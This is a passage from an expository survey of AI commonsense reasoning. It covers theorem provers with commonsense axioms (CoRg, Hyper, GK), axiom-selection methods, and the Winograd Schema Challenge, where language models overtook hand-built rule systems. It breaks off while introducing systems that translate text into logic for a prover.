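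According to Barthelmeß and colleagues, Hyper very rarely finds a proof in such applications. It usually runs out of time and returns an open branch, a partial model that lists the facts derived so far. For the sentence about the rising sun, these facts include sun(sk0) and is_instance(sk0, astronomicalBody), where sk0 is the name Hyper gives the sun.

A partial model can run to thousands of lines, which is too much for the network. CoRg therefore removes the brackets, invented names and duplicates, leaving only the words. The two facts about the sun become "sun" and "astronomicalBody", and a whole model usually shrinks to fewer than 100 words. CoRg looks up each word in a word embedding, a table that assigns every word a list of numbers (300 in this case). Programs learn these numbers from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The network takes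 the words for the premise and for one answer as input, and estimates how well they fit together. CoRg picks the answer with the higher estimate.

### What the prover contributed

The CoRg team's results from 2019 were poor compared with other methods of the time:

| Method | Correct on COPA's test questions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| CoRg, using Hyper's partial models | 52.5% |
| CoRg's network, using only the original sentences | 55.6% |
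| Counting how often the words occur together in text | 58.8% |
| An early system from 2011 | 65.4% |
| OpenAI's pretrained language model | 78.6% |

The prover made no measurable contribution. The network did slightly better without it, although a gap of three points on 500 questions could be due to chance. Giving Hyper more background axioms did not help either. The network got almost every training question right, which suggests that it had memorized them. The team blamed the shortage of training data, since even its smallest network was far too large to train on 1,000 examples.

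However, this is a poor test of theorem proving, because the network never received most of what the prover had worked out. CoRg discards the structure of each model, so a model in which a dog chases a cat yields the same words as one in which the cat chases the dog. Hyper was in effect a slow way to add related words to each sentence. A list of words can also lose a "not", and Schon, Siebert and Stolzenburg (2020) later studied how to treat negation when a program turns text into logic.

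The axioms were also the wrong kind. Adimen-SUMO mostly classifies things, so it included the fact that the sun is an astronomical body but nothing about shadows. In another COPA problem, a pond freezes over for the winter, and the right answer is that people skated on it. The team tried to build an explanation from the axioms that Hyper had used, but the best they found was that freezing involves cooling, and no axiom connected a frozen pond with winter sports.

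### Turning ConceptNet into axioms

For knowledge of that kind the team turned to ConceptNet, a public network of everyday facts, many of them written by people. It stores facts as triples, such as (dog, hasA, fur). A program can turn this triple into

∀x (dog(x) → ∃y (hasA(x, y) ∧ fur(y))),

or "every dog has some fur". Barthelmeß and colleagues report that translating most of the English part this way produced 2,927,402 axioms.

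The translation has two weaknesses. It turns a loose association into a rule without exceptions, so a hairless dog contradicts the axiom. Each rule also works in only one direction, which Schon and colleagues noticed in the shadow problem. ConceptNet links the sun to light and light to shadows, but the second link runs the wrong way for this question, so a prover that starts from the sun never reaches a shadow. They suggested generating a second rule for the opposite direction. That would complete the chain but add as many as three million axioms, many of them doubtful, such as the one needed here, which implies that wherever there is light, there is a shadow.

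Hyper cannot load even the original three million. Selecting only the facts that mention words in the question still leaves too many, because "sun" alone has 637 incoming and 1,000 outgoing links in ConceptNet, and "shadow" has another 1,025. Using ConceptNet therefore requires a good method of axiom selection, which Bar-Hillel asked McCarthy for in 1958.

### Selecting axioms by their rarest symbol

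The most widely used method, SInE, dates from 2011. It relies on the idea that an axiom is mainly about its rarest symbol. Let occ(s) be the number of axioms that contain the symbol s. Then s triggers an axiom A if s occurs in A and, for every symbol s′ in A,

occ(s) ≤ t · occ(s′).

The number t, called the tolerance, is at least 1. With t = 1, only the rarest symbol in an axiom can trigger it.

SInE starts with the symbols in the question and selects every axiom that any of them triggers. It then does the same with all the symbols in those axioms, and continues for a chosen number of rounds.

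Schon (2022), in *Selection Strategies for Commonsense Knowledge*, illustrates symbol frequencies with an axiom from Adimen-SUMO which states that whatever a carnivore eats is an animal:

∀x, y, z (instance(x, carnivore) ∧ instance(y, eating) ∧ agent(y, x) ∧ patient(y, z) → instance(z, animal)).

Here y is an act of eating, its agent x is the eater, and its patient z is the thing eaten. The symbol counts determine the tolerance at which each symbol starts to trigger the axiom:

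| Symbol | Count in Adimen-SUMO | Tolerance needed |
|---|---|---|
| carnivore | 5 | 1 |
| eating | 6 | 1.2 |
| animal | 63 | 12.6 |
| agent | 140 | 28 |
| patient | 183 | 36.6 |
| instance | 4,237 | 847.4 |

At the default tolerance, the rule selects the axiom for a question about carnivores but not for one that mentions only eating. It also keeps "instance" from pulling in more than half of the ontology. But it treats "carnivore" and "eating" differently only because their occurrence counts differ by one, which has little to do with what the axiom is about.

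SInE ignores what the names of symbols mean. In an everyday knowledge base the names are mostly English words, and word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, can measure how similar two of them are. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two words' lists, u and v. It equals u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the embedding that CoRg used, "dog" and "puppy" score 0.84, while "dog" and "car" score 0.13.

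With Similarity SInE, which Furbach, Krämer and Schon introduced in 2019, the k words most similar to an axiom's rarest symbol can also trigger the axiom. A question about a puppy can then select an axiom about dogs even if no axiom links the two words. Schon's own method, vector-based selection, averages the vectors of each axiom's symbols instead of using triggers. It does the same for the question and selects the k axioms closest to it. The average gives rarer symbols more weight, with symbol s weighted by log(N / occ(s)) in a knowledge base of N axioms. In the axiom above, "carnivore" gets about 13 times the weight of "instance".

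Schon compared the methods on statements that were generated automatically from Adimen-SUMO and that its axioms should entail. For each of two provers, Hyper and the stronger E, she drew 1,000 statements that the prover had failed to prove from the full ontology in 15 seconds. The two sets differ, so the results in the columns below are not comparable between provers.

| Selection method | Proofs by Hyper | Proofs by E |
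|---|---|---|
| SInE | 13 | 14 |
| Similarity SInE, 50 similar words | 257 | 63 |
| Similarity SInE, 100 similar words | 538 | 265 |
| Similarity SInE, 150 similar words | 436 | 276 |

Using Similarity SInE with 100 similar words, Hyper found about 40 times as many proofs as with SInE. With 150, it found fewer than with 100, probably because the extra axioms overloaded it. Similarity SInE also depends on how well the ontology's symbols are matched to ordinary words. When Schon added looser matches for symbols that had none, Hyper's total fell from 538 proofs to 163.

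Vector-based selection did about as well as plain SInE with Hyper, and worse with E. Proofs often need general axioms that resemble no particular topic, for example that a subclass of a subclass is a subclass. On a word-association test, however, vector-based selection did far better than SInE. Each of the 48 puzzles gives three words, such as "tulip", "daisy" and "vase", and asks for a word that connects them, here "flower". Schon checked whether the connecting word appeared among axioms selected from about 125,000 ConceptNet triples. With vector-based selection, five axioms were enough in half of the puzzles and 100 were enough in 96%. With SInE, the word appeared in only 37.5% of the puzzles, even with an average of 2,046 axioms selected. SInE selected nothing for the flower puzzle because none of the three words was a symbol in the knowledge base.

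The two tests measure different things. A system like CoRg only collects related words, so finding axioms on the right topic is enough. A prover needs every axiom used in the proof, including those unrelated to the topic.

### Attaching numbers to axioms

Even well-chosen everyday axioms are only usually true, so longer arguments from them are less reliable. If each step is 95% reliable and the steps are independent, the chance that ten steps are all sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and for fourteen steps it is below half. At that rate, Cyc's hundred-step arguments would be sound less than 1% of the time, so most of their steps must be nearly certain for the conclusions to be useful. A classical prover doesn't account for this loss of reliability and reports a conclusion as proved regardless of the proof's length.

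Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology, built the resolution prover GKC for large knowledge bases and then extended it into GK, which keeps track of this doubt. In the design described in *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning* (Tammet, 2020), each axiom has a confidence between 0 and 1, and each resolution step multiplies the confidences of the two clauses it combines. Suppose "Tweety is a bird" has a confidence of 0.8, "birds can fly" 0.9, and "things that can fly are fast" 0.7. The conclusion "Tweety is fast" then has a confidence of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504.

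A separate argument can raise this figure. If Tweety is in the air with confidence 0.8, and things in the air are fast with confidence 0.9, the second argument yields 0.72. When the two arguments are independent, their combined confidence is 0.504 + 0.72 − 0.504 × 0.72, or about 0.86. GK also searches for proofs that Tweety is not fast and subtracts their confidence.

GK can also work with a contradictory knowledge base, which matters because large collections of everyday facts usually contain contradictions. A classical prover could prove anything from conflicting reports about the wet chair, even that Tweety is fast. GK avoids this by discarding any contradiction that does not depend on the question.

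Numbers do not replace exceptions. A confidence of 0.9 that birds fly applies to penguins as much as to sparrows, when in fact nearly all the birds that can't fly belong to a few species. GK therefore also has default rules like Reiter's. It writes "birds normally fly" as an ordinary clause with one extra part, called a blocker:

¬bird(x) ∨ flies(x) ∨ block(0, ¬flies(x)).

The 0 is the rule's priority. If the question is which things fly, and Pingu is a penguin, GK first finds a proof that Pingu flies unless something shows that Pingu doesn't. It then searches for a proof of ¬flies(Pingu), finds one, and rejects Pingu as an answer. That second proof may contain blockers of its own, which GK checks in the same way with less and less time. The 2022 version spent half its time looking for answers and divided the rest among the checks. Once a check's share fell below a millisecond, GK assumed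 there was no exception.

### How GK did on its test problems

GK's project page, *A commonsense reasoner*, compares it with the answer set solvers clingo and DLV on versions of the penguin problem:

| Version | clingo | DLV | GK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | solved | solved | solved |
| With function symbols | never finished | never finished | 0.4 seconds |
| With 1,000 named objects | 8 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
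| With 2,000 named objects | 100 seconds | 60 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

GK also solved a version with 100,000 objects in 5 seconds. The solvers are slower because they first replace each rule with all its instances, one for every combination of objects. This first stage never ends if one of the rules is that a bird's father is a bird, because there is also the father's father, and so on. GK works with the general rules and creates only the instances that a proof needs. The comparison uses a toy problem chosen to show this advantage, and the solvers are excellent at what they were designed for, according to the page.

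GK's developers have also tried it on real collections of everyday facts. In *Knowledge Integration for Commonsense Reasoning with Default Logic*, Järv, Tammet and colleagues (2022) merged ConceptNet, WordNet and Quasimodo into rules with confidences and exceptions. With about two million rules and facts already in memory, GK can answer simple questions in a one-second run.

One of these questions is whether a bird without wings can fly. The developers wrote a general rule that if a kind of thing uses a part for some ability, a member without that part lacks the ability. ConceptNet and Quasimodo supplied the facts that birds have wings and can fly. When "birds have wings" and "birds can fly" had equal priority, whether GK proved that the wingless bird could not fly depended on how much time it had. It always found the proof once the developers gave "birds have wings" the higher priority.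 This is a small change, but somebody has to notice that it is needed, and two million rules could contain many such conflicts.

Missing knowledge is a problem here too. In 2020, Tammet looked through the large public collections and found no evidence that they contained basic facts such as "birds fly, but dead birds don't", or much about human family relationships.

### Keeping track of shared evidence

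In *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search*, Tammet (2026) corrects two faults in how GK combined confidence values. One was that GK compared the evidence for and against a claim only at the end of an argument. Suppose GK has confidence 0.5 that some animal is a bird, 0.5 that it is not, and 0.9 that birds fly. The old version reported 0.45 for "it flies", because it found a proof of that conclusion and none of the opposite. In the new version, the evidence for and against the animal being a bird cancels out, so GK reports no support for flying and names the disputed premise.

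The other fault was counting the same evidence twice. Suppose GK assigns a confidence of 0.5 to rain having fallen, and two rules, each with confidence 0.9, lead from rain to a slippery path, one through mud and one through wet leaves. Each proof has a confidence of 0.45, and treating them as independent gives about 0.70. But both proofs fail if it did not rain, so their combined confidence cannot be above 0.5. The 2020 formula roughly allowed for shared premises but could still give more than 0.6. The new GK records which premises each proof uses and calculates 0.5 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.495.

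GK now reports four numbers, for supporting evidence, opposing evidence, conflict and ignorance, so a user can tell a dispute from a lack of information. These numbers are only as reliable as the input confidences, which Tammet does not claim are accurate probabilities. His tests use small examples to check the calculations, not how often GK is right about the world. GK also counts a statement entered twice as two pieces of evidence. This is a risk for a knowledge base merged from several collections, which may have copied the same fact from one another.

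### Trivial consequences

Some psychologists doubt that work like this can lead to anything resembling human reasoning. The blog post *New paper on why machines can’t reason yet* says that "all theorem provers draw trivial and silly deductions". In classical logic, "it rained" entails "it rained or the moon is made of cheese", "it rained and it rained", and infinitely many other statements that nobody would bother to infer.

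*Why Machines Don't (yet) Reason Like People* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2019) lists several differences between people and theorem provers. People come up with their own conclusions as well as evaluating proposed ones. They take shortcuts that sometimes fail, and they often give up a premise when they find an inconsistency. They also use words such as "if" and "or" in senses that differ from their meanings in logic. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird favour programs that compute possibilities instead of proofs.

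The charge of triviality is only partly true of resolution provers. If "it rained" is the only clause, resolution has nothing to combine it with, so it derives nothing about the moon. But such provers still produce many useless conclusions, like the endless line of Anna's ancestors. Hyper's partial model for the dog and the bone contained 122 predicates, including "calcium", "collar" and "wolf".

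GK deals well with inconsistency and partly with shortcuts. It ignores contradictions that are irrelevant to the question, withdraws conclusions when it finds an exception, and gives less weight to long arguments than to short ones. In the interview *Thinking is founded on models of possibilities* (2019), Johnson-Laird says AI's biggest discovery about reasoning is the need for tentative conclusions that a system can withdraw.

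The CoRg side replies that a prover should take the meaning of words into account, as people do. In *On Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and Consciousness*, Furbach (2024) cites an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Fewer than 25% correctly choose the vowel and the odd number. When the cards show drinks and drinkers' ages, and the rule is that nobody under 21 may drink beer, about 75% choose correctly, although the logic is the same. Furbach concludes that an automated reasoner must use meaning too, and proposes selecting axioms with word embeddings.

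The experiment supports less than Furbach wants. It suggests that meaning affects how people draw an inference, but Similarity SInE uses meaning only to choose which axioms to load, not in the proof itself.

A reasoner also can't use similarity alone to decide which conclusions are worth drawing. Barthelmeß and colleagues ran Hyper on the dog and the bone, grouped the resulting words by similarity, took one group as the new topic, and repeated the process. One run went from the dog to animals, gardening, mowing the lawn, the weather and finally water. They offer this as a model of mind-wandering, and it is a fair one, but it doesn't model reasoning that aims to find something out.

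Khemlani and Johnson-Laird are therefore right that these systems don't reason as people do. Schon, Siebert and Stolzenburg (2019) accept in *The CoRg Project* that people do not follow the rules of classical logic. This difference matters little for a program that answers questions, because the questioner has already decided what is worth knowing, and COPA also supplies the two possible answers. It matters much more for a reader of the Mona Lisa story, who has to realize there was a theft before anyone asks about one.

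## The Winograd Schema Challenge: language models pass a test meant for reasoners

A program can do better than chance on COPA just by counting which words often occur together. In 2010 Hector Levesque, who had worked with Brachman on logical representations, designed a test to make such shortcuts useless. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on language contained the first example. Each Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, and the difference changes which of two people or things a pronoun refers to.

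### One word changes the answer

The best-known pair comes from Levesque's first collection:

- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" is the trophy.
- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small." Here "it" is the suitcase.

A contestant sees one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and chooses between the two nouns. A rule such as "take the noun nearest the pronoun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right half the time, the same as guessing.

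*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) set out which sentence pairs to exclude. In one excluded pair, women stop taking pills because "they" are either pregnant or carcinogenic. Pills cannot be pregnant, so a reader can tell who "they" are without the rest of the sentence. In another, a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going either so fast or so slow. Racing cars and speed appear together so often in text that a program could answer by association. A proper schema had to be "Google-proof", meaning no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would settle it.

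To answer the trophy question, a reader has to know that a thing doesn't fit when it is too large or its container is too small, and neither sentence states that fact. Levesque and colleagues wrote of Winograd's original example that using background knowledge was "the only explanation that makes sense" of people's ability to answer. They concluded that a machine that passed the test would very probably be behaving in a way that shows thinking when people do it. They thought McCarthy's approach was the most likely to succeed, but wrote "so be it" if statistical methods worked better.

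The argument moves from how people answer to how a machine would have to answer, and some colleagues doubted this step from the start. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis et al., 2022) prints an email that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent Davis in February 2011. Hofstadter predicted that the prize would attract clever engineers who would find brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding.

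### Deriving the answer from axioms

In 2015 Bailey, Harrison and colleagues, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge and Reasoning about Correlation*, published a logic for such sentences. Lifschitz, who had worked on the Yale shooting problem and the egg, was one of them. They start from the idea that the right answer makes the two halves of the sentence support each other. They write F ⊕ G when hearing either statement would make the other more plausible. In terms of probability, this means that P(F ∧ G) > P(F) · P(G). For the sentence with "too small", the main steps are:

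1. Fits(trophy, suitcase) ⊕ Large(suitcase). This applies a general axiom that fitting into something goes with that thing's being large.
2. ¬Fits(trophy, suitcase) ⊕ ¬Large(suitcase). If two statements are correlated, so are their negations.
3. ¬Fits(trophy, suitcase) ⊕ Small(suitcase). A further axiom makes a physical object small exactly when it is not large.

Line 3 links the failure to fit to the suitcase being small, so "it" refers to the suitcase. The sentence with "too big" needs a different axiom, one that links fitting to the object inside being small.

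The axioms are rough. Step 3 does not allow for a medium-sized suitcase. Another schema, about a sculpture that rolls off a shelf, relies on an axiom that nothing rolls off a level surface. Bailey and colleagues concede that an earthquake would refute the axiom, and they would have preferred a default rule.

A more serious limit is that correlations do not form chains. If you toss two coins, "the first coin lands heads" is correlated with "at least one coin lands heads", which is correlated with "the second coin lands heads", but the two coins are independent. So the logic cannot get from a cause to a distant effect by linking correlations the way a prover links ordinary implications.

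Bailey and colleagues judged that correlation could explain the answer in 72 of the first 100 sentences on Davis's list. In *Using Answer Set Programming for Commonsense Reasoning in the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), Arpit Sharma (not the Sharma who improved Cyc's search) later credited them with solving 72 problems. This overstates what they did, because they worked through only three schemas, wrote the axioms for each by hand, and left the automation of their logic for later.

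The same paper credits Peter Schüller with solving eight problems in 2014. Schüller's *Tackling Winograd Schemas by Formalizing Relevance Theory in Knowledge Graphs* deals with sentences in which both readings are consistent with everything the reader knows. For example, a council could refuse a permit because the demonstrators feared violence, although nobody reads the sentence that way. Deduction cannot rule out such a reading, so Schüller turned to relevance theory, an account of how listeners choose the interpretation most worth their effort.

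### Supplying the knowledge by hand

Sharma's own systems put the knowledge in a different form. To work out who was weak in "The man could not lift his son because he was so weak", the program receives a rule:

IF person1 cannot lift someone because person2 is weak, THEN person1 is the same as person2.

The program turns the sentence and the rule into graphs, with words as nodes and grammatical roles as links. An answer set solver, like those used for the frame problem, then searches the sentence's graph for a copy of the rule's graph. Here "person1" matches the man and "person2" matches "he", so "he" refers to the man.

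An early version, described by Sharma, Vo and colleagues in *Towards Addressing the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2015), found its rules on the web. A search for sentences containing "could not lift", "because" and "weak" returned one about a weak girl who could not lift something. Since "she" occurs twice in that sentence and refers to the same person both times, the program inferred that the one who is weak is the one who fails to lift. The team tried the method on 71 of the 282 problems then available, and each of the 71 needed one of two simple kinds of causal knowledge. The program answered 53 and got 49 right. In one of the problems it got wrong, Bob paid for Charlie's college education and the program had to decide which of them was grateful. Its search had found someone sarcastically grateful for having "paid the price for my stupidity", so it inferred that the person who pays is grateful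 and chose Bob.

By 2019 Sharma had a larger set of 291 problems and compared three arrangements:

| Sentence graphs | Rules | Correct, out of 291 |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | By hand | 240 (82%) |
| By program | By hand | 200 (69%) |
| By program | By program, from web searches | 120 (41%) |

The first row is weak evidence of reasoning, because each handwritten rule almost restates the problem it solves. The drop from the first row to the third is more informative. The program lost 40 problems to parsing errors and another 80 in the search for knowledge, partly because Sharma had limited access to a search engine. It gave no answer when it lacked a rule, and every answer it gave in this experiment was right. If it had guessed at the remaining 171 problems, its expected overall score would have been about 71%.

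The method could not handle 51 of the problems at all, because they need more than a single rule. In 26 of them, the reader has to combine several facts. For example, when Mary tucks her daughter Anne into bed so that "she" can work, the reader must know that a child in bed may sleep and that a parent whose child is asleep may be free. The other 25 require comparing likelihoods. When Sam paints shepherds with sheep and "they" end up looking like dogs, it helps to know that sheep look more like dogs than shepherds do.

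In *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1*, Brandon Bennett instead studied one schema in depth. In Winograd's original sentence, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it refers to the demonstrators. According to Bennett, resolving this example alone takes a rich ontology, detailed common-sense knowledge and special inference mechanisms.

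### The contest of 2016

The challenge ran as a competition only once, at an international AI conference in July 2016. Good schemas had proved hard to write. Davis managed about three an hour, and many promising sentences had no natural partner. The organizers therefore began with a qualifying round of 60 unpaired pronoun problems, taken or adapted from published books, including some by Laura Ingalls Wilder and P. G. Wodehouse. In a typical problem of this kind, from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother some gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own. A reader can tell that "she" is Mrs. March, because the baby really is the mother's.

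Six systems entered the challenge. The best, which used a neural network trained on pairs of causes and effects, scored 58%. Most of the others relied on stored knowledge, but Kocijan and colleagues report that the systems' builders had included only the facts needed for the published examples. On new examples, these systems did no better than chance. Davis's egg variants were meant to expose the same weakness.

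### Language models overtake the rules

A language model can take the test without any rules. In the simplest method, a program replaces the pronoun with each candidate noun in turn and checks which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on questions of the same type. The table gives scores on the standard set of 273 schema sentences and on WinoGrande, a larger set built to be harder.

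| System | Year | Standard set | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with knowledge from web searches (Emami and others) | 2018 | 57.1% | |
| Small purpose-built language models | 2018 | 63.7% | |
| GPT-2, without fine-tuning | 2019 | 70.7% | |
| BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun questions | May 2019 | 72.5% | |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | November 2019 | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 2020 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
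| UNICORN, fine-tuned on several common-sense tests | 2021 | | 91.3% |
| People | | 92.1% | 94% |

The human score on the standard set comes from a study that used 143 of the set's sentences. Another study reported a human score of only 86.5% but didn't describe its method.

GPT-2's score is almost exactly what Sharma's program would have scored if it had guessed whenever it had no rule, so the two approaches were roughly level in early 2019. Language models pulled ahead within a year. Sharma had argued that a statistical model would go wrong on "The fish ate the worm. It was tasty", because "fish" and "tasty" so often occur together in text. That was a reasonable concern about models that rely on word counts, but larger models learned more than Sharma expected.

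A team led by Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, achieved the 72.5% in the table. In 2011 the language researcher Ed Hovy had told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge.

### Shortcuts and leaked answers

High scores prove little if the questions are easier than they look. Researchers who examined the standard set in 2018 found that 37 of its 273 sentences could be solved by association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. A program can choose the roof because roofs are repaired more often than trees. But these sentences cannot account for most of the improvement, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score about 57%.

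WinoGrande was an attempt to remove such clues. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 sentences, giving them a random topic for each one so that they would not repeat themselves. A filtering program then used RoBERTa to convert every sentence into a list of numbers and trained many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. It discarded the sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, because these presumably contained giveaways. This left 12,282 sentences.

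The filter missed some flawed questions. Kocijan and colleagues found one that asks which of two men had "terrible nerves", the one with bipolar disorder or the one with anxiety, which word association answers easily. Another says that a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths, then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square". Worse, the filter often deleted one sentence of a pair and kept the other. They counted 56% of the remaining sentences as having lost their partner. Levesque's guarantee against shortcuts depended on the pairs, because a clue that favours the same noun in both sentences must give the wrong answer in one of them. If only one sentence remains, the clue may give the right answer.

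A model trained on web text may also have read the answers, since the schemas have been online since 2011 and hundreds of articles about AI quote the trophy sentence. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that such leaks, leftover clues and lenient scoring together explained much of the apparent progress. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models fell significantly. They analyzed only models fine-tuned for the task, so their finding does not apply to GPT-3's score of 88.3%, though models like GPT-3 are the most exposed to leaks.

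One result suggests that leaks are not the main explanation. A widely used set of language tests includes a version of the challenge whose 145 test questions come from schemas that Davis and the other designers had never published. By June 2019 a fine-tuned model had scored 89% on it, compared with about 96% for people. Not all of these questions come in pairs either, so some shortcuts may remain, but no model could have memorized the answers from the web.

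### What the designers concluded

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, Morgenstern and Gary Marcus, accept that language models have beaten the challenge but deny that this shows the models have common sense. In their view, the challenge succeeded in being easy for people and simple to mark, but failed as a measure of common-sense reasoning.

The challenge's designers had never properly argued that success at resolving pronouns would carry over to common sense in general. The schemas also left out large areas of everyday knowledge. Only one involves a person's beliefs about someone else's beliefs, none deals with ethical choices, and hardly any concern crafts such as knitting. Because the answers were multiple choice, models did not have to explain them. Other researchers later wrote correct and incorrect explanations for the schemas, some by first deriving the answer in first-order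 logic. Up to 2022, models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right explanation.

The challenge's designers assumed that a machine would need common-sense knowledge to interpret the pronouns because people use it to do so. Kocijan and colleagues now admit that this was a mistake. But the scores have two possible explanations. A machine may be able to interpret the pronouns without knowing that large things do not fit into small ones, or the models may have learned that fact from text and used it. Kocijan and colleagues adopt the first explanation, which preserves the view that language models lack common sense, without ruling out the second.

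It describes how to tell a model that knows the facts about fitting from one that has only learned a pattern in sentences about pronouns. The same facts apply to a trophy in a suitcase, a picture on a page and a quart of milk in a bottle. They also apply to planning how to load a van, programming a robot to do it, and cutting an article to a word limit. A model that knows these facts should be able to use them in all these tasks, while one that has only learned the pattern should fail once the task changes.

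Critics who dismiss a test after machines pass it risk making the claim that machines lack common sense impossible to refute. Kocijan and colleagues partly avoid this by proposing that the next tests require machines to read a long document and give free-form answers to free-form questions, or to carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Such tests hardly existed in 2022. Of the 48 tasks tagged as common sense in one large collection, only one allowed free-form answers, and only to a limited class of questions.

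### Everyday reasoning after the challenge

Pronoun tests can no longer separate strong models from people, or from one another. UNICORN was within three points of the human score on WinoGrande in 2021. People score between about 90% and 96% on most sets of this kind, so the remaining errors may be due to the questions as much as the models. GPT-4 also got full marks on the broader common-sense questions of Hendrycks and colleagues. Much stronger models have since replaced it, and they routinely answer open-ended questions about long documents and carry out new tasks from written instructions, which is roughly what the designers of the challenge asked for.

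Many published lists of language models' mistakes are therefore out of date. In 2020, for example, Marcus and Davis showed that GPT-3 failed on an example from a 1972 thesis about children's stories, but this doesn't show that later models would fail too.

Critics now fault language models for unreliability rather than missing knowledge. At the end of 2025 d'Avila Garcez wrote in *Neurosymbolic AI* that two faults of the early models remained: they still invented things, such as articles that do not exist, and small changes to a question could change their answers. The evidence for the second fault is a 2024 study in which changing only the names in a mathematics problem affected how well models solved it. Models have improved a great deal since, so the study does not show how current ones behave, but it is a reason to test them the same way. This is also a different kind of failure from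 the old ones, because a model that solves a problem about Anna and then fails on the same problem about Maria does not lack the relevant knowledge.

### Does general intelligence need explicit logic?

The schemas are the strongest evidence that a machine can learn common sense without anyone writing it in logic. Researchers who wrote axioms needed a new one for almost every sentence, and in 2016 their systems could not answer sentences the researchers had not prepared for. Language models, which were given no axioms, overtook those systems within three years. This does not refute the knowledge-level view.

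On the other side, d'Avila Garcez argues that general intelligence has to be reliable and that reliability requires combining formal reasoning with learning. In the proposed cycle, researchers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason with them, put the corrected knowledge back into a smaller network, and continue training. A network that has compared towers of blocks might yield the rule that if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. Researchers can then use logic to apply this rule to towers of any height, including ones taller than any in the training data.

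A second argument is that errors build up over a long chain of steps if each step is an approximate calculation. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", for example, a system must first identify Stevie Wonder and then his mother. Rules of the form "if A then B, if B then C" do not accumulate errors in this way, however many are chained together.

Both arguments work well for "taller than", which has no exceptions, but less well for common sense. A network trained on sparrows and robins might yield the rule that all birds fly, and a prover would then conclude that penguins fly. Exact steps don't make a chain of everyday rules reliable either, because the uncertainty that GK tracks builds up whether a prover or a network does the chaining. Logic prevents mistakes in applying the rules, but the mistakes in everyday reasoning are often in the rules themselves. There is also a practical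 obstacle, since d'Avila Garcez describes extracting knowledge from models as large as today's as a daunting task, "if not impossible".

In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) would give logic a larger role. People would encode common-sense knowledge for a reasoner called s(CASP), with neural networks serving mainly as its interface to the world. Like GK, s(CASP) works with general rules instead of all their instances. It reasons backwards from a question and can print the steps behind each answer. They claim that it meets all sixteen requirements for trustworthy AI that Lenat and Marcus drew up when they proposed pairing Cyc with language models. Some of the examples are weak. To illustrate analogy, they describe a chatbot that moves from *Titanic* to *Catch Me If You Can* because Leonardo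 DiCaprio acts in both, a connection that a database could find.

They also cite a survey in which 76% of AI professionals thought current approaches unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This is evidence about expert opinion in 2025, but it doesn't show support for any particular alternative, since people who expect some new kind of neural network to be necessary would have answered the same way.

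People are the standard example of general intelligence, but they are not sound reasoners. They get several per cent of Winograd schemas wrong, and most fail the abstract version of Wason's card problem. If general intelligence means what people have, it cannot require deduction that is guaranteed to be correct. Formal reasoning is easier to justify as a requirement for machines that control aircraft or prescribe drugs, where a normal human error rate may be too high.

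Definitions also make the dispute harder to settle. D'Avila Garcez counts a language model that writes and runs a program as neurosymbolic, because running the program manipulates symbols according to fixed rules. By that definition, many current systems already combine learning with formal reasoning, and their successes would support his side. A useful experiment has to separate what a model does unaided from what it does with a program or prover.

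The strongest evidence that learning is enough would be success on new, unpublished questions, each in several versions that differ in one detail, as in Levesque's pairs and Davis's egg problem. Models without a formal reasoner would have to match people on all the versions, use the same fact across different tasks, and lose no more accuracy than people do as the chain of inferences gets longer. The opposite view predicts that accuracy will keep falling with every added step, even in larger models, and that adding a formal reasoner will stop the fall. To test that on common sense, researchers would have to give a model the same everyday questions with and without the reasoner, and allow the same amount of computation in both cases.

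## Language models that translate text into logic for a prover

To measure what formal reasoning adds to a language model, researchers need a system in which the two do separate jobs. Two American groups built such systems, *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) and *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023). In both, a language model translates a text into formulas, and a prover or other solver works out what follows from the formulas alone. Cyc's staff had written such formulas by hand, and the CoRg project had used its neural network only after the prover, to interpret the results.

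### From a paragraph to an answer

One of the texts that Pan and colleagues used is about a woman named Karen. Without two sentences that turn out not to matter, it contains this information:

1. If a Netflix show is popular, Karen binge-watches it.
2. Karen downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it.
3. *Black Mirror* is a Netflix show, and Karen does not download it.

The question is whether it is true, false or uncertain that *Black Mirror* is popular. GPT-4 received a description of the formal language, a few examples and the text, and wrote these formulas:

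1. ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x))
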